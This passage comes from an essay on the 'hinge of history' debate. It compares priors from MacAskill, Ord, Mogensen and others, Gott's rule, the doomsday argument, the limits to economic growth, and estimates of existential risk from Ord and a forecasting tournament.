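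MacAskill argued in his reply to Kiely that being the most influential person in a world with few people is much less important than being the most influential person in a world with very many, and that only the second should interest a longtermist. If the present generation is the last, its most influential members are more influential than their contemporaries but nobody else, so the hinge hypothesis would be true, but in a rather trivial way.

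Kiely answered that a future may be short *because* people failed to meet a challenge they could have met. Those people would have been enormously influential, since influentialness measures what people could do, and they could have brought a vast population into existence. This is a good answer if the danger is one that people can reduce, but if humanity ends in a disaster nobody could have prevented, the last generation had no such power.

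Mogensen's correction therefore shows that population figures alone cannot refute Parfit's version of the hypothesis, but it does not support the idea that we are now deciding the fate of a vast future. To support that idea, someone would have to show that the danger is real, that people can reduce it, and that a long future would follow.

The size of the prior also depends on whether one counts people or periods. Kiely worked by century. He added up the chance that civilisation ends in each century, divided by the number of centuries there would then have been:

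P(this century is the most influential) = P(ends in 1st) + ½ P(ends in 2nd) + ⅓ P(ends in 3rd) + …

With a 1% risk in every century, this comes to about 4.7%. With a 10% risk in this century and then no risk until the thousandth, it comes to about 10.1%, while dividing one by the average number of centuries would give 0.1%. Mogensen and Kiely both assume a 10% chance of an early end, but Mogensen's 1 in 77,000 is much lower than Kiely's 10.1% because only one in 7,700 living people can be among the top million. Parfit's claim was about centuries, so Kiely's way of counting fits it better.

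MacAskill's argument still fails if it counts only the people who have lived so far. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100,000. But MacAskill already believes that people today are more influential than those of any earlier time, and Mogensen notes that the self-sampling assumption gives this belief a low prior too. MacAskill bases the belief on historical arguments about knowledge and opportunity, which are no more formal than the arguments he thinks are too weak to show that we live at the hinge of history.

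### Ord's prior, which favours early times

Ord argued in the comments on the 2019 post that the uniform prior, which treats every person or century alike, is the wrong starting point. An event such as extinction or lock-in can happen only once. If the risk in each century is the same, the event is less likely to happen in a later century than in an earlier one, because it may already have happened.

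To estimate an unknown risk, Ord used Laplace's rule of succession. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without an event of this kind, so the rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance of one in the next century. Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which treats very high and very low risks as more likely than those in between. After *n* centuries without an event, this prior gives a chance of 1 ÷ (2*n* + 2), or 1 in 4,002 for 2,000 centuries.

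He then suggested measuring history in lives instead of years. By his estimate, about one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as roughly a twentieth of human history instead of a two-thousandth. This raises the prior to about 5% with Laplace's rule, or 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior. Modest evidence could then raise the probability above 10%.

MacAskill said that he felt "a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat", and he gave several specific objections:

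- Ord's prior is for a different claim. A lock-in event may be likely this century without anyone now alive being able to affect it.
- The same method gives absurd answers about other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to think it 50% likely that she was the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow.
- The probabilities do not add up. If exactly three people will ever live, one of them must be the most influential. Laplace's rule gives the first a chance of 1/2, the second 1/2 × 1/3 and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which makes 3/4 in all.
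- As with the estimates for global collapse, the answer depends heavily on the starting date.

Ord replied that he would not use the method for arbitrary superlatives when the population is known. He uses it where one event prevents another, or where the total number of people who will ever live is unknown. For example, if there may never be a thousandth person, the first person is more likely than the thousandth to be the strongest ever. He also argued that if a uniform prior makes it almost certain that this century is not decisive, it makes it almost certain that humanity will not go extinct or lock in its values this century. He thought that conclusion was itself suspicious, since nobody should be able to rule out extinction by counting the people who might live afterwards.

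The record is a problem for Ord too. Laplace's rule gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the first 2,000 centuries would pass without the event, and Ord admitted that this "reflects poorly on the prior". He had also argued that someone unsure which prior to use should mix them, and that even a modest weight on his would produce a substantial probability. For example, a one-tenth weight on 5% gives 0.5%, which is half a million times as high as one in 100 million. MacAskill answered that a person who began with such a mixture should have shifted towards priors with a very low risk as centuries passed without the event. Ord agreed that this could reduce or remove the effect.

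In his chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a "red herring". He accepts that earlier people may be more likely to be influential but treats the reasons for this as evidence, to be weighed after the prior is set. Ord said that his formula was mainly an illustration and that his main point was that the prior should fall over time. MacAskill agreed that it should but thought that Ord's version fell much too steeply. Their priors range from 1 in 20 to one in a million trillion, and neither found a neutral way to choose among them.

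### The improbability of being early

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that living at the most important time seems fishy mostly because of how early we live, and only slightly because of our influence. He estimated that about a tenth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so being in the most influential century would be only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people, which we already believe we are.

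His point becomes clearer if MacAskill's one in a million trillion is split in two. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 10^11 ÷ 10^24, or 10^−13. Suppose that the million most influential people all belong to that early group. The chance of being one of them, for someone already in the group, is 10^6 ÷ 10^11, or 10^−5. Multiplying the two gives MacAskill's figure:

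10^−13 × 10^−5 = 10^−18

Anyone who expects a vast future has already accepted the first factor, which accounts for most of the improbability. The remaining probability is 1 in 100,000, and evidence with a Bayes factor of about 11,000 would raise it to 10%.

The calculation assumes that the most influential people live early. If they are spread evenly over history, being early does not raise the prior above 10^−18. Shlegeris thinks it reasonable in advance to expect them early, since a small population on one planet is easier to destroy than one spread across many star systems. MacAskill expects influence to grow with knowledge, which would put the most influential people later. The dispute is therefore largely about what makes people influential, which cannot be settled by counting people.

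Shlegeris also argues that if we find it incredible to be so special, we have to doubt that we are early. That would mean that the future is short, that we live in a computer simulation, or that we are deeply confused in some other way. MacAskill had raised the simulation idea in his 2019 post. Later people would probably want to study the most influential time more than other periods, and might simulate it many times. An observer who seems to live at the hinge would then be unusually likely to be in a simulation, where the future may be short and it is unclear how best to act. MacAskill was reluctant to put much weight on this and preferred a more banal explanation, that some of the arguments that we live at the hinge are not very strong.

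### Who has the burden of proof

Karnofsky addressed the same objection in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* (2021). He accepted that a century picked at random from billions of years would be very unlikely to be the most important. But we know a good deal about our century before we consider any forecast about AI, including that its economic growth is exceptionally fast and cannot continue for long. He argued that this knowledge makes the burden of proof much lighter than odds of one in many millions would imply.

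Karnofsky also preferred to begin with the event that would make the century important. If advanced AI would be decisive whenever it arrived, the first question is when people are likely to build it, and an ordinary base rate can help answer that. He pointed to a report by his colleague Tom Davidson, which treated the years of AI research so far as a run of failed attempts, much as Laplace's rule does. The report ignored all evidence about how the research was going and still gave a central estimate of about an 8% chance that advanced AI would be built by 2036.

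This is a fair way to estimate when a technology will arrive, and such a claim would not need a Bayes factor of ten million. But the hinge hypothesis also requires that AI have permanent effects, that people now be able to influence them, and that no later event matter as much. MacAskill could accept Davidson's estimate and doubt only these further claims. Instead, he argues that if it is incredible that we are among the most influential people ever, then any theory that implies it must also be wrong, including Bostrom's account of a superintelligent machine whose goals determine the whole future.

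*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, another forum post, observes that this inference can be reversed. A person who finds Bostrom's theory fairly plausible may reject the self-sampling prior on learning that it makes the theory almost impossible. The post suggests being uncertain about the prior, which would give such theories a non-negligible probability. The choice between the prior and the theory depends on whether a person is more confident in a rule about random observers or in an account of how a technology would work.

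### The next thousand years

Nobody can be sure of passing resources to people a million years from now. Gregory Lewis, commenting on the 2019 post, therefore suggested comparing ourselves only with people whom our resources might reach. MacAskill used this idea in his chapter to formulate a weaker claim, that we are among the most influential people who will live over the next 1,000 years.

He estimates that between billions and hundreds of billions of people will live in that time. If there are 100 billion, the prior for being among the top million is 1 in 100,000. That is still low, but a thousand times as high as with 100 trillion people.

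The prior is again much higher when we count periods instead of people. *Some initial thoughts* supposes that the next 1,000 years contain a single 20-year period in which altruists should spend their money instead of saving it. The prior probability that we are in that period is 1 in 50. The post says that this should make us sceptical but "doesn't seem overwhelming". Evidence with a Bayes factor of only 5.4 would raise the probability to 10%, and a factor of 49 would raise it to 50%.

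| Claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Among the top million of a trillion trillion people (MacAskill) | 1 in a million trillion | 110 million billion |
| Among the top million of a hundred trillion people (MacAskill) | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| Among the top million of the next 100 billion people | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 |
| Among the top million, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last (Mogensen) | 1 in 77,000 | 8,600 |
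| A decisive event next century, counting centuries (Ord, Laplace's rule) | 1 in 2,002 | 220 |
| In the one 20-year period for spending out of the next 1,000 years (*Some initial thoughts*) | 1 in 50 | 5.4 |
| A decisive event next century, counting lives (Ord, Laplace's rule) | 1 in 20 | 2.1 |

Much of the range exists because the rows do not all describe the same claim. Quoting the first row, for example, does not answer someone who believes the claim in the sixth.

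MacAskill has another reason for doubting the weaker claim. The usual arguments for the hinge rest on the facts that humanity lives on one planet, early in its history, in a time of unusually fast growth. Those facts may distinguish the next few centuries from the distant future, but most of them will probably still hold in a hundred years. The weaker claim therefore has less evidence for it, despite its higher prior, because much of what seemed to favour the present applies equally to people living soon after us.

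### When typicality points to an early end

Anyone who assumes that we are typical observers to show that our time is ordinary must also accept the uncomfortable implication that we do not live at the very beginning of a vast history.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned this thought into a forecasting rule, which he published in *Nature* in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing made the moment of his visit special, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the wall in the middle half of its existence. The wall would last another three times its age if he was at the start of that middle half, and another third of its age if he was at the end. He therefore predicted that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

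For 95% confidence, Gott assumed that the observer is somewhere in the middle 95% of the total duration. If a fraction *f* has passed, then

time remaining = time passed × (1 − *f*) ÷ *f*

If *f* is 0.975, the time remaining is 1/39 of the time passed, and if *f* is 0.025, it is 39 times the time passed. Gott took *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old, so humanity should last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million years more. The upper limit is less than a hundredth of the billion years that MacAskill allows for life on Earth.

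The forecast becomes more alarming if it counts births instead of years. With 100 billion people born so far, the rule allows between 2.6 billion and 3.9 trillion more. At about 130 million births a year, that would take between 20 and 30,000 years. The rule does not determine whether to count births or years, yet the lower limit depends greatly on the choice.

The main objection to Gott's rule is that it works only for people who know almost nothing about a thing except its age. In 2000 the physicist Carlton Caves made a list of two dozen dogs and their ages, and offered to bet that each of the six oldest would die before reaching twice its current age. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of living that long, but anyone who knows about dogs would side with Caves. We also know more about humanity than its age, including the evidence on natural extinction and the existence of nuclear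 weapons.

Gott's rule also implies that a vast future is extremely unlikely but still enormously important in terms of expected value, as Ord pointed out in the comments on MacAskill's post. The chance that the total number of people will exceed *k* times the number so far is 1/*k*, so a future of a trillion trillion people has a probability of about 10^−13. But each tenfold increase in the possible population adds the same amount to the expected total, about 230 billion people if 100 billion have lived so far. Because there is no largest possible population, the expected total is infinite. Ord warned that this result is fragile, since the expected total would be only about 20 trillion if the population could never exceed 10^100.

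### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a related argument that can take other knowledge into account. A person starts with the probability they already give to an early end, then treats their place in the order of births as evidence.

Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that you think the smaller total only 1% likely. You are roughly the 100 billionth person. If you are a random member of the human race, the chance of having exactly that place is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 200 trillion in the second. Your place in the order is therefore 1,000 times as probable if the total is small:

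odds of an early end = 1/99 × 1,000 ≈ 10 to 1

A 1% fear of an early end has turned into a 91% expectation, without any news about weapons, diseases or machines.

Many people suspect the argument is flawed, but it is hard to say exactly how. One difficulty is choosing the reference class. The argument treats you as a random human, but it gives different answers if the class includes earlier species of *Homo* or intelligent descendants who are no longer human, and nothing in the argument determines which class to use.

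The best-known reply adds the *self-indication assumption*, that your existence is evidence that many observers exist. A world with 1,000 times as many people has 1,000 times as many chances for you to be one of them, so the assumption gives it 1,000 times as much weight. This exactly cancels the doomsday argument, and the chance of an early end returns to 1%. MacAskill accepts the assumption.

Bostrom objects to the self-indication assumption with the case of the *presumptuous philosopher*. Physicists have narrowed the options to two equally well-supported theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, since the one with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true. Most people think the physicists should run the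 experiment. Ord compared MacAskill's uniform prior to this case because it too seems to settle a factual question without empirical investigation.

Mogensen's correction holds under the self-indication assumption because people know when they live. The assumption weights each possible future by its population. If people did not know when they lived, this weighting would also undo the correction, and the prior for being among the million most influential people would fall to 1/E(*N*), the formula he rejected. Both futures in his example contain the present generation, so knowing when one lives cancels the extra weight on the more populous future. The short future keeps its 10% probability, and the prior is still at least 1 in 77,000.

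MacAskill notes that his argument is more than a version of the doomsday argument, because it still works under the self-indication assumption. Even if we should expect a vast population, we can still ask whether we are among its most influential members. Mogensen's earlier paper, *Doomsday Rings Twice* (2019), showed that this leads to a second doomsday argument. If our time seems to be a crucial one, and it is very unlikely that we are among the most important people who will ever live, we should become more confident that few people will come after us. The self-indication assumption does not block this argument as it does the first. Mogensen avoids this conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future at all.

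## The argument from fast growth and a small, early civilisation

MacAskill thinks the best evidence against his own conclusion is the speed at which the world economy is growing. MacAskill puts it at about 3.5% a year and argues that nothing close to this can last. Suppose output grew by only 2% a year, roughly the pace of the richest countries. It would double every 35 years, and after 10,000 years it would have grown by a factor of

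1.02^10,000 ≈ 10^86

By his count, that comes to 10^19 economies the size of today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. If growth like this has to be brief, the people who live through it are unusual in a way anyone can check.

### Why present growth cannot last

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, made the original calculation with a faster growth rate, with output doubling every fifteen years. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, kept to 2% and estimated when the economy would become too large for the galaxy's atoms to support.

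| Version | Growth | Years | Output multiplied by | Today's world economies per atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Doubles every 15 years | 10,000 | 10^200 | 10^130 |
| MacAskill | 2% a year | 10,000 | 10^86 | 10^19 |
| Karnofsky | 2% a year | 8,200 | 3 × 10^70 | At least 3 |

MacAskill's result implies about 10^67 atoms in the galaxy, a thousandth of the number that Hanson and Karnofsky use. With their number, he would get 10^16 world economies per atom. The difference hardly matters, because an economy growing at 2% a year becomes a thousand times larger in about 350 years.

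*The future of growth* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) describes how the physicist Tom Murphy reached much earlier limits by looking at energy. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would rise tenfold every century. At that rate, solar panels would have to cover all the land on Earth within 350 years, and the oceans too within 400. People would need the Sun's entire output after about 1,350 years and the output of every star in the galaxy after 2,500. Fusion would not help for long, since any power source would have to produce more power than the Sun within 1,400 years.

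Settling other galaxies would not sustain 2% growth indefinitely either. Nothing travels faster than light, so after *t* years people could control at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light-years, and its volume grows only with the cube of *t*. Between the years 10,000 and 10,035, that volume would grow by about 1%, while an economy growing at 2% a year would double.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected, in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), that wealth need not depend on matter. He imagined a universe with one inhabitant and an excellent virtual-reality machine, in which anything the person thinks of happens, and asked why we shouldn't call that standard of living infinitely higher than ours.

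In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky tried to picture what such values would mean. If the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, a year of such seconds would be worth about 3 × 10^7 times that output. If every atom in the galaxy became a person enjoying a year like that, growth of 2% would reach the total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky counts ten times too many seconds in a year, which delays his date by little more than a century.) For growth to continue at that rate for about another 1,200 years, each of those years would have to become 20 billion times more valuable.

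He does not claim to have proved this impossible. Ord had raised a related difficulty in 2009, which a commenter quoted under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *This Can't Go On*. Physicists conjecture that any region of space has a finite number of distinguishable states, which would limit the value it could hold, but nobody knows how high that limit is. Ord is right that counting atoms does not settle the matter. Still, anyone who expects 2% growth to continue for another 10,000 years needs a better reason than a trend that is only about two centuries old.

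The argument does not apply to slower growth. At 0.1% a year, output would be only about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 years, which breaks no known law of physics.

### Rival readings of the long record

Growth of a few per cent a year is just as unusual compared with the past. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call the agricultural and industrial revolutions the two most extreme technological transformations in history. Earlier societies also had bursts of prosperity, but these faded, whereas growth has continued since the Industrial Revolution.

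Researchers disagree about the pattern behind this growth. In a paper from 2000, Hanson described the past two million years as a sequence of three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode, output grew at a fairly steady rate, and each mode grew roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. If a fourth mode follows the same pattern, it should begin within about a century and double the world economy in days or weeks. Two transitions are very little evidence for a rule, and Hanson said they only weakly suggested a third.

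David Roodman saw a smooth acceleration instead. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he fitted a curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. Leaving out the random shocks he allowed for, the central idea is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

where *Y* is world output and *s* and *B* are constants that he estimated from the data. If *B* were zero, the economy would grow at a fixed rate. Roodman put *B* at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half, and each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. The times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, as in the series that led Schmidhuber's imaginary historian to 1540. Roodman's middle forecast had output becoming infinite in about 2047. Nobody expects that to happen. Karnofsky takes it to mean that growth would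 speed up until it met some physical limit.

The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds more people.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, doubted in a 2020 essay that the ancient data could reveal such a curve. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so economists reconstruct it largely from population figures, which for much of the ancient world are little better than guesses. The better data from recent centuries show a sharp acceleration around the Industrial Revolution, which could be part of a smooth curve, the start of one of Hanson's modes or a break that happened only once. On Roodman's reading, another acceleration is due soon, whereas a single break gives no reason to expect one. Garfinkel's doubts also limit the defence that growth figures, unlike lists of great events, do not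 depend on fading memory, since it works only for periods in which somebody took measurements.

Earlier forecasters extended similar curves. According to Walter Russell Mead, writing for the Hudson Institute, the historian Henry Adams tried to measure how much physical force people could control. Adams judged that society was a thousand times more energetic in 1900 than in 1800, and expected the gap between pure thought and the material world to close around 2025. Mead thinks ChatGPT fulfilled this prediction a few years early, but the prediction is so vague that many developments could seem to fulfil it.

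Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a more precise prediction in 1960. They fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Their formula gives more than a trillion people for early October 2026, while the real number is a little over eight billion. The curve had fitted the past well, but population growth peaked within a decade of their paper because people had fewer children as they became richer and better educated. That broke the feedback loop behind the long acceleration. The acceleration could resume if something other than people, such as artificial intelligence, began to supply the ideas.

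### Slower growth and fewer births

World output has already departed from Roodman's pattern. According to estimates in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, annual growth peaked at 5.9% around 1965 and had fallen to 3.5% by 2012, although output doubled three times in between. Under a strict version of Roodman's rule, three doublings would have raised growth from 5.9% to about 18%. His model allows for shocks, so one slow half-century does not refute it, but the essay identifies no earlier case in which the economy doubled three times without growing faster. It suggests that the fastest growth in all of history may already have happened.

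Growth has also slowed at the *economic frontier*, meaning the countries that already use the best technology and can't grow by copying others. Output in the United States rose by about 3.5% a year in the second half of the twentieth century and by about 2% a year after 2000. It rose by 2.8% in 2024, but one year is too short to establish a trend. Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites a review of long-range projections which found that growth per person will most likely keep declining in most countries.

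Birth rates have fallen further than most forecasters expected. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations put the world average at 2.25 births per woman, down from about 5 in the 1960s and 3.3 in 1990. South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75. The UN expected world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then shrink.

The economist Charles Jones, whom MacAskill cites, worked out what this could do to growth if new ideas come from people. In his simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to the population. If growth starts at *g* a year and the population shrinks at a rate of η a year, income per person eventually levels off at

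*e*^(*g*/η) times its starting level

If growth starts at 2% and the population shrinks by 1% a year, income would never exceed about 7.4 (*e*^2) times its present level. Growth would fall to 1% within 70 years and to 0.5% within 140. The model leaves out machines that generate ideas, and birth rates could recover.

A slowdown of this kind makes the present more special, because the sooner fast growth ends, the smaller the share of history it takes up.

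### Whether every view of the future is strange

Karnofsky sees three ways the present growth rate could end. Growth could *stagnate*, *explode* until it meets a limit, or *collapse* in a catastrophe. An explosion would be short, because an economy that doubled every year would hit the limit on atoms within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would hit it within 20 years.

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky says he thinks civilisation could develop the means to spread through the galaxy this century, though he admits that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur. Even if it took 500 years, or 100,000 years with many collapses on the way, the delay would be less than a pixel wide on a timeline of the galaxy's history. People alive now would still be among the very first members of a civilisation that could last for billions of years.

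The remaining possibility is that humanity never spreads, because space settlement is too hard, people don't want it, or they destroy themselves first. Karnofsky gives such possibilities a combined probability of more than half, but he thinks it would take extraordinary confidence to rule settlement out. He would call our situation ordinary only if the galaxy were already full of life or space travel seemed hopeless.

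The argument is persuasive against people who expect a vast future, because delaying it by a few thousand years would still leave us living in a strange period. It is weaker against someone who expects humanity to stay near the Sun and eventually die out, as most species do. That person need not be certain, and Gott's rule would lead us to expect a short future. Karnofsky also concedes that the 100,000-year version lacks the same urgency for our generation, so his argument implies that a very long era is strange but gives little evidence about 2026 in particular.

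### A small civilisation in one place

MacAskill finds it significant that everyone alive lives on one planet. If humanity settles other stars, nearly everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilisation of many worlds, in which each person has less influence. Each person today is about one part in 8 billion of humanity. With a billion people around each of 100 million stars, each would be one part in 10^17, some 12 million times less. A given fortune would also be a smaller share of a larger economy. Someone with a billion dollars can now spend about a 100,000th of what the world produces in a year.

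People can also reach one another almost instantly. A message crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second, but it would take four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. A treaty or a new moral idea can now spread to the whole of humanity within a lifetime, which would be impossible once people lived thousands of light-years apart. (Whether spreading out would also make humanity safer is a separate question.)

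If only a small population mattered, people in the past would have had more influence than we do. The world had roughly half a billion people in 1600, so each person made up a share of humanity about 15 times as large as each of us does today. But no one in 1600 could reach everyone else, and people in Europe and Australia did not know of each other. The world has had both a small population and fast worldwide communication only since the telegraph.

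Hanson had described this combination in *This is the Dream Time*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias. He expects our distant descendants to live in scattered, slow-growing societies close to subsistence, much as our hunting ancestors did. A brief era of rapid growth and a single connected world separates these two long eras. He suggests that our descendants may see it as the time when a few decisions about whether to cooperate, for example over nuclear weapons or global warming, permanently determined which paths were open to them. He returned to the idea in The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), where he treats today's single world culture as a historical anomaly.

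His forecast of subsistence depends on some groups continuing to have many children until population outgrows wealth, but governments or cultural change could prevent that. The point about connection depends only on the distances between stars.

Holding a large share of the whole gives people lasting influence only if the effects of their choices survive. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay compares civilisation to a balloon with shifting patterns on its surface. Patterns present while someone inflates the balloon grow with it, and later ones stay small. The essay calls this plausible but "far from clear". People in 2126 will probably have almost as large a share as we do, and could undo much of what we choose.

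MacAskill accepts that our small numbers should make us think it much more likely that we live at the hinge of history. He adds that these conditions may last a long time, since people could remain on Earth for tens of thousands of years and then within the solar system for even longer. Light takes less than an hour to travel from one side of the asteroid belt to the other, so a civilisation of that size would still be easy to reach and influence.

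### An era of what length?

How much this raises the probability for our own century depends on how long the unusual era lasts. Suppose, as MacAskill does for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the most influential time comes during a period of unusually high growth. Since such growth can't last much beyond 10,000 years, we should give at least 10% to the claim that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. But that span contains a hundred centuries, and 10% spread evenly over them is

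10% ÷ 100 = 0.1% a century

This probability is far above one in a million trillion, but raising it to 10% would still require a Bayes factor of about 110.

The even spread probably gives our century too low a probability, because it assumes that growth lasts 10,000 years, the longest the number of atoms allows. If growth ends within three centuries, after about two centuries so far, the same 10% spread over those five centuries gives 2% each. MacAskill also argues that the faster people invent things, the more likely they are to find whichever technology decides the future. Karnofsky points out that Isaac Asimov's history of science and discovery, which starts four million years ago, gives 553 of its 654 pages to the time since 1500. He admits that reference books favour the recent past, but that bias can hardly explain the whole imbalance. The argument raises the probability for the twentieth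 and twenty-second centuries as well as our own.

Some readers of Karnofsky's calculation objected, in effect, that it would not matter for a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers that a few millennia are a very short time to an imagined observer who has watched life for billions of years. That is a good reason to call the era short. But a donor who will live another fifty years needs to know whether those years differ from the next five hundred, and the observer's timescale is too coarse to show this.

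Rapid change can even reduce a person's influence. MacAskill points out that in a stable world, an altruist can fund a project that takes centuries to pay off, and few others will compete because most people care about their own lifetimes. Rapid change removes this advantage. A donor who endowed water troughs for London's horses in 1880 would have been helping few horses by 1950. Fast growth may therefore make a time pivotal while making it harder for anyone to influence, as with MacAskill's hunter-gatherer.

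### Murphy's view that modernity is temporary

In *The Intransigence of Now*, Murphy agrees that the present is abnormal but expects it to end in decline. He defines modernity as either the 10,000 years since farming began or the few centuries at its height. He thinks most people assume that it will continue indefinitely or lead to ever more advanced stages. He expects instead a long period closer to the age of hunting and gathering, in which people keep some of what they learned in modernity but live within ecological limits.

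His reason is that modern life destroys the living world it depends on. *Dream Presentation* (2026), a post on his blog Do the Math, describes a sixth mass extinction that was accelerating before fossil fuels became important. On this view, solar panels and wind farms would mainly preserve a way of life whose scale is the problem. He also dismisses a greener, more modest modernity as a fantasy.

An unsustainable way of life must end, almost by definition. Murphy also claims that its successor will be closer to hunting and gathering than to a steady industrial society. That claim needs evidence about how many people the Earth can support and with what technology, but in *The Intransigence of Now* he refers to "numerous indicators" without setting them out. Growth can stop without a fall in living standards, and shrinking populations would ease some of the pressure he describes.

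If he is right, the growth calculation still holds, but the hinge hypothesis in MacAskill's form fails because there would be too few future people. If ten million people at a time lived sustainably for a million years, with a new generation every thirty years, there would be about 330 billion of them in total. That is roughly three times as many as have lived so far, but far fewer than a trillion trillion. People alive now could still affect all of them, because a species that dies out this century will be missing from their world too.

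## The argument from danger

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined the same sequence of events on many planets: life appears, intelligence evolves, and a species discovers the laws of nature and learns to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come safely through the time of perils, while the rest perish. Sagan believed that humanity had entered this period because its power had grown faster than its wisdom.

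MacAskill thinks Sagan influenced Parfit, who called the next few centuries humanity's most dangerous. Parfit gave one reason in his 2015 talk. He thought nuclear war probably would not end human history, but a very large asteroid or various other things could. Settling other parts of space would protect people against many of these dangers, so the danger is greatest now, while everyone lives on one planet.

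Ord set out the view at length in *The Precipice* (2020). Asteroids and supervolcanoes have always threatened humanity, but since the invention of nuclear weapons people have created much larger risks. Ord hopes that if people handle these risks well, they will reach *existential security*, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low.

The view requires both that existential risk is high now and that it will later fall to a low level and stay there. Most of the evidence people offer is only about the present.

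### Ord's estimate of one in six

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He gave the highest chance, 1 in 10, to artificial intelligence (AI) whose goals conflict with ours, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He gave nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, and natural causes 1 in 10,000. Most of the remainder comes from other human-made dangers, including ones that nobody has foreseen. The total is about 1,700 times his figure for natural causes, and about 140 times the upper limit on natural risk that he and Snyder-Beattie derived from humanity's long survival.

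These numbers are Ord's own degrees of belief after studying each danger, not the results of a formula, and he usually rounded them to the nearest factor of ten. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the estimates' purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude". Rounding matters most for AI. If that estimate of 1 in 10 could stand for anything between 3% and 30%, the total could be as low as one in ten or as high as one in three.

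In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reviewed how the risks had changed in the four years since the book. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered, which made the world safer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the risk had been lower than people feared all along.

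The risk from nuclear weapons had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the money for arms reduction work had stopped funding it. Larger arsenals would matter because Ord had kept his estimate low partly because there was no known way for existing arsenals to cause extinction.

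Ord found that some developments had lowered the risks from pandemics and AI while others had raised them. Scientists produced several Covid-19 vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and laboratories kept making pathogens more dangerous to study them. Governments had begun to take AI risk seriously, but companies were racing to build more powerful systems. Ord gave no new estimates because none of the risks had changed by close to a factor of ten.

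### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One person's degrees of belief are weak support for such an important premise, so it helps to know what other informed people think. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute reports that 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. The other 80 were experts, most of them specialists in particular dangers.

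Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons. They could win prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked yet, so for distant dates the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute compares the superforecasters' figures for each cause with Ord's.

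| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe in 100 years | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 9% | 1% |

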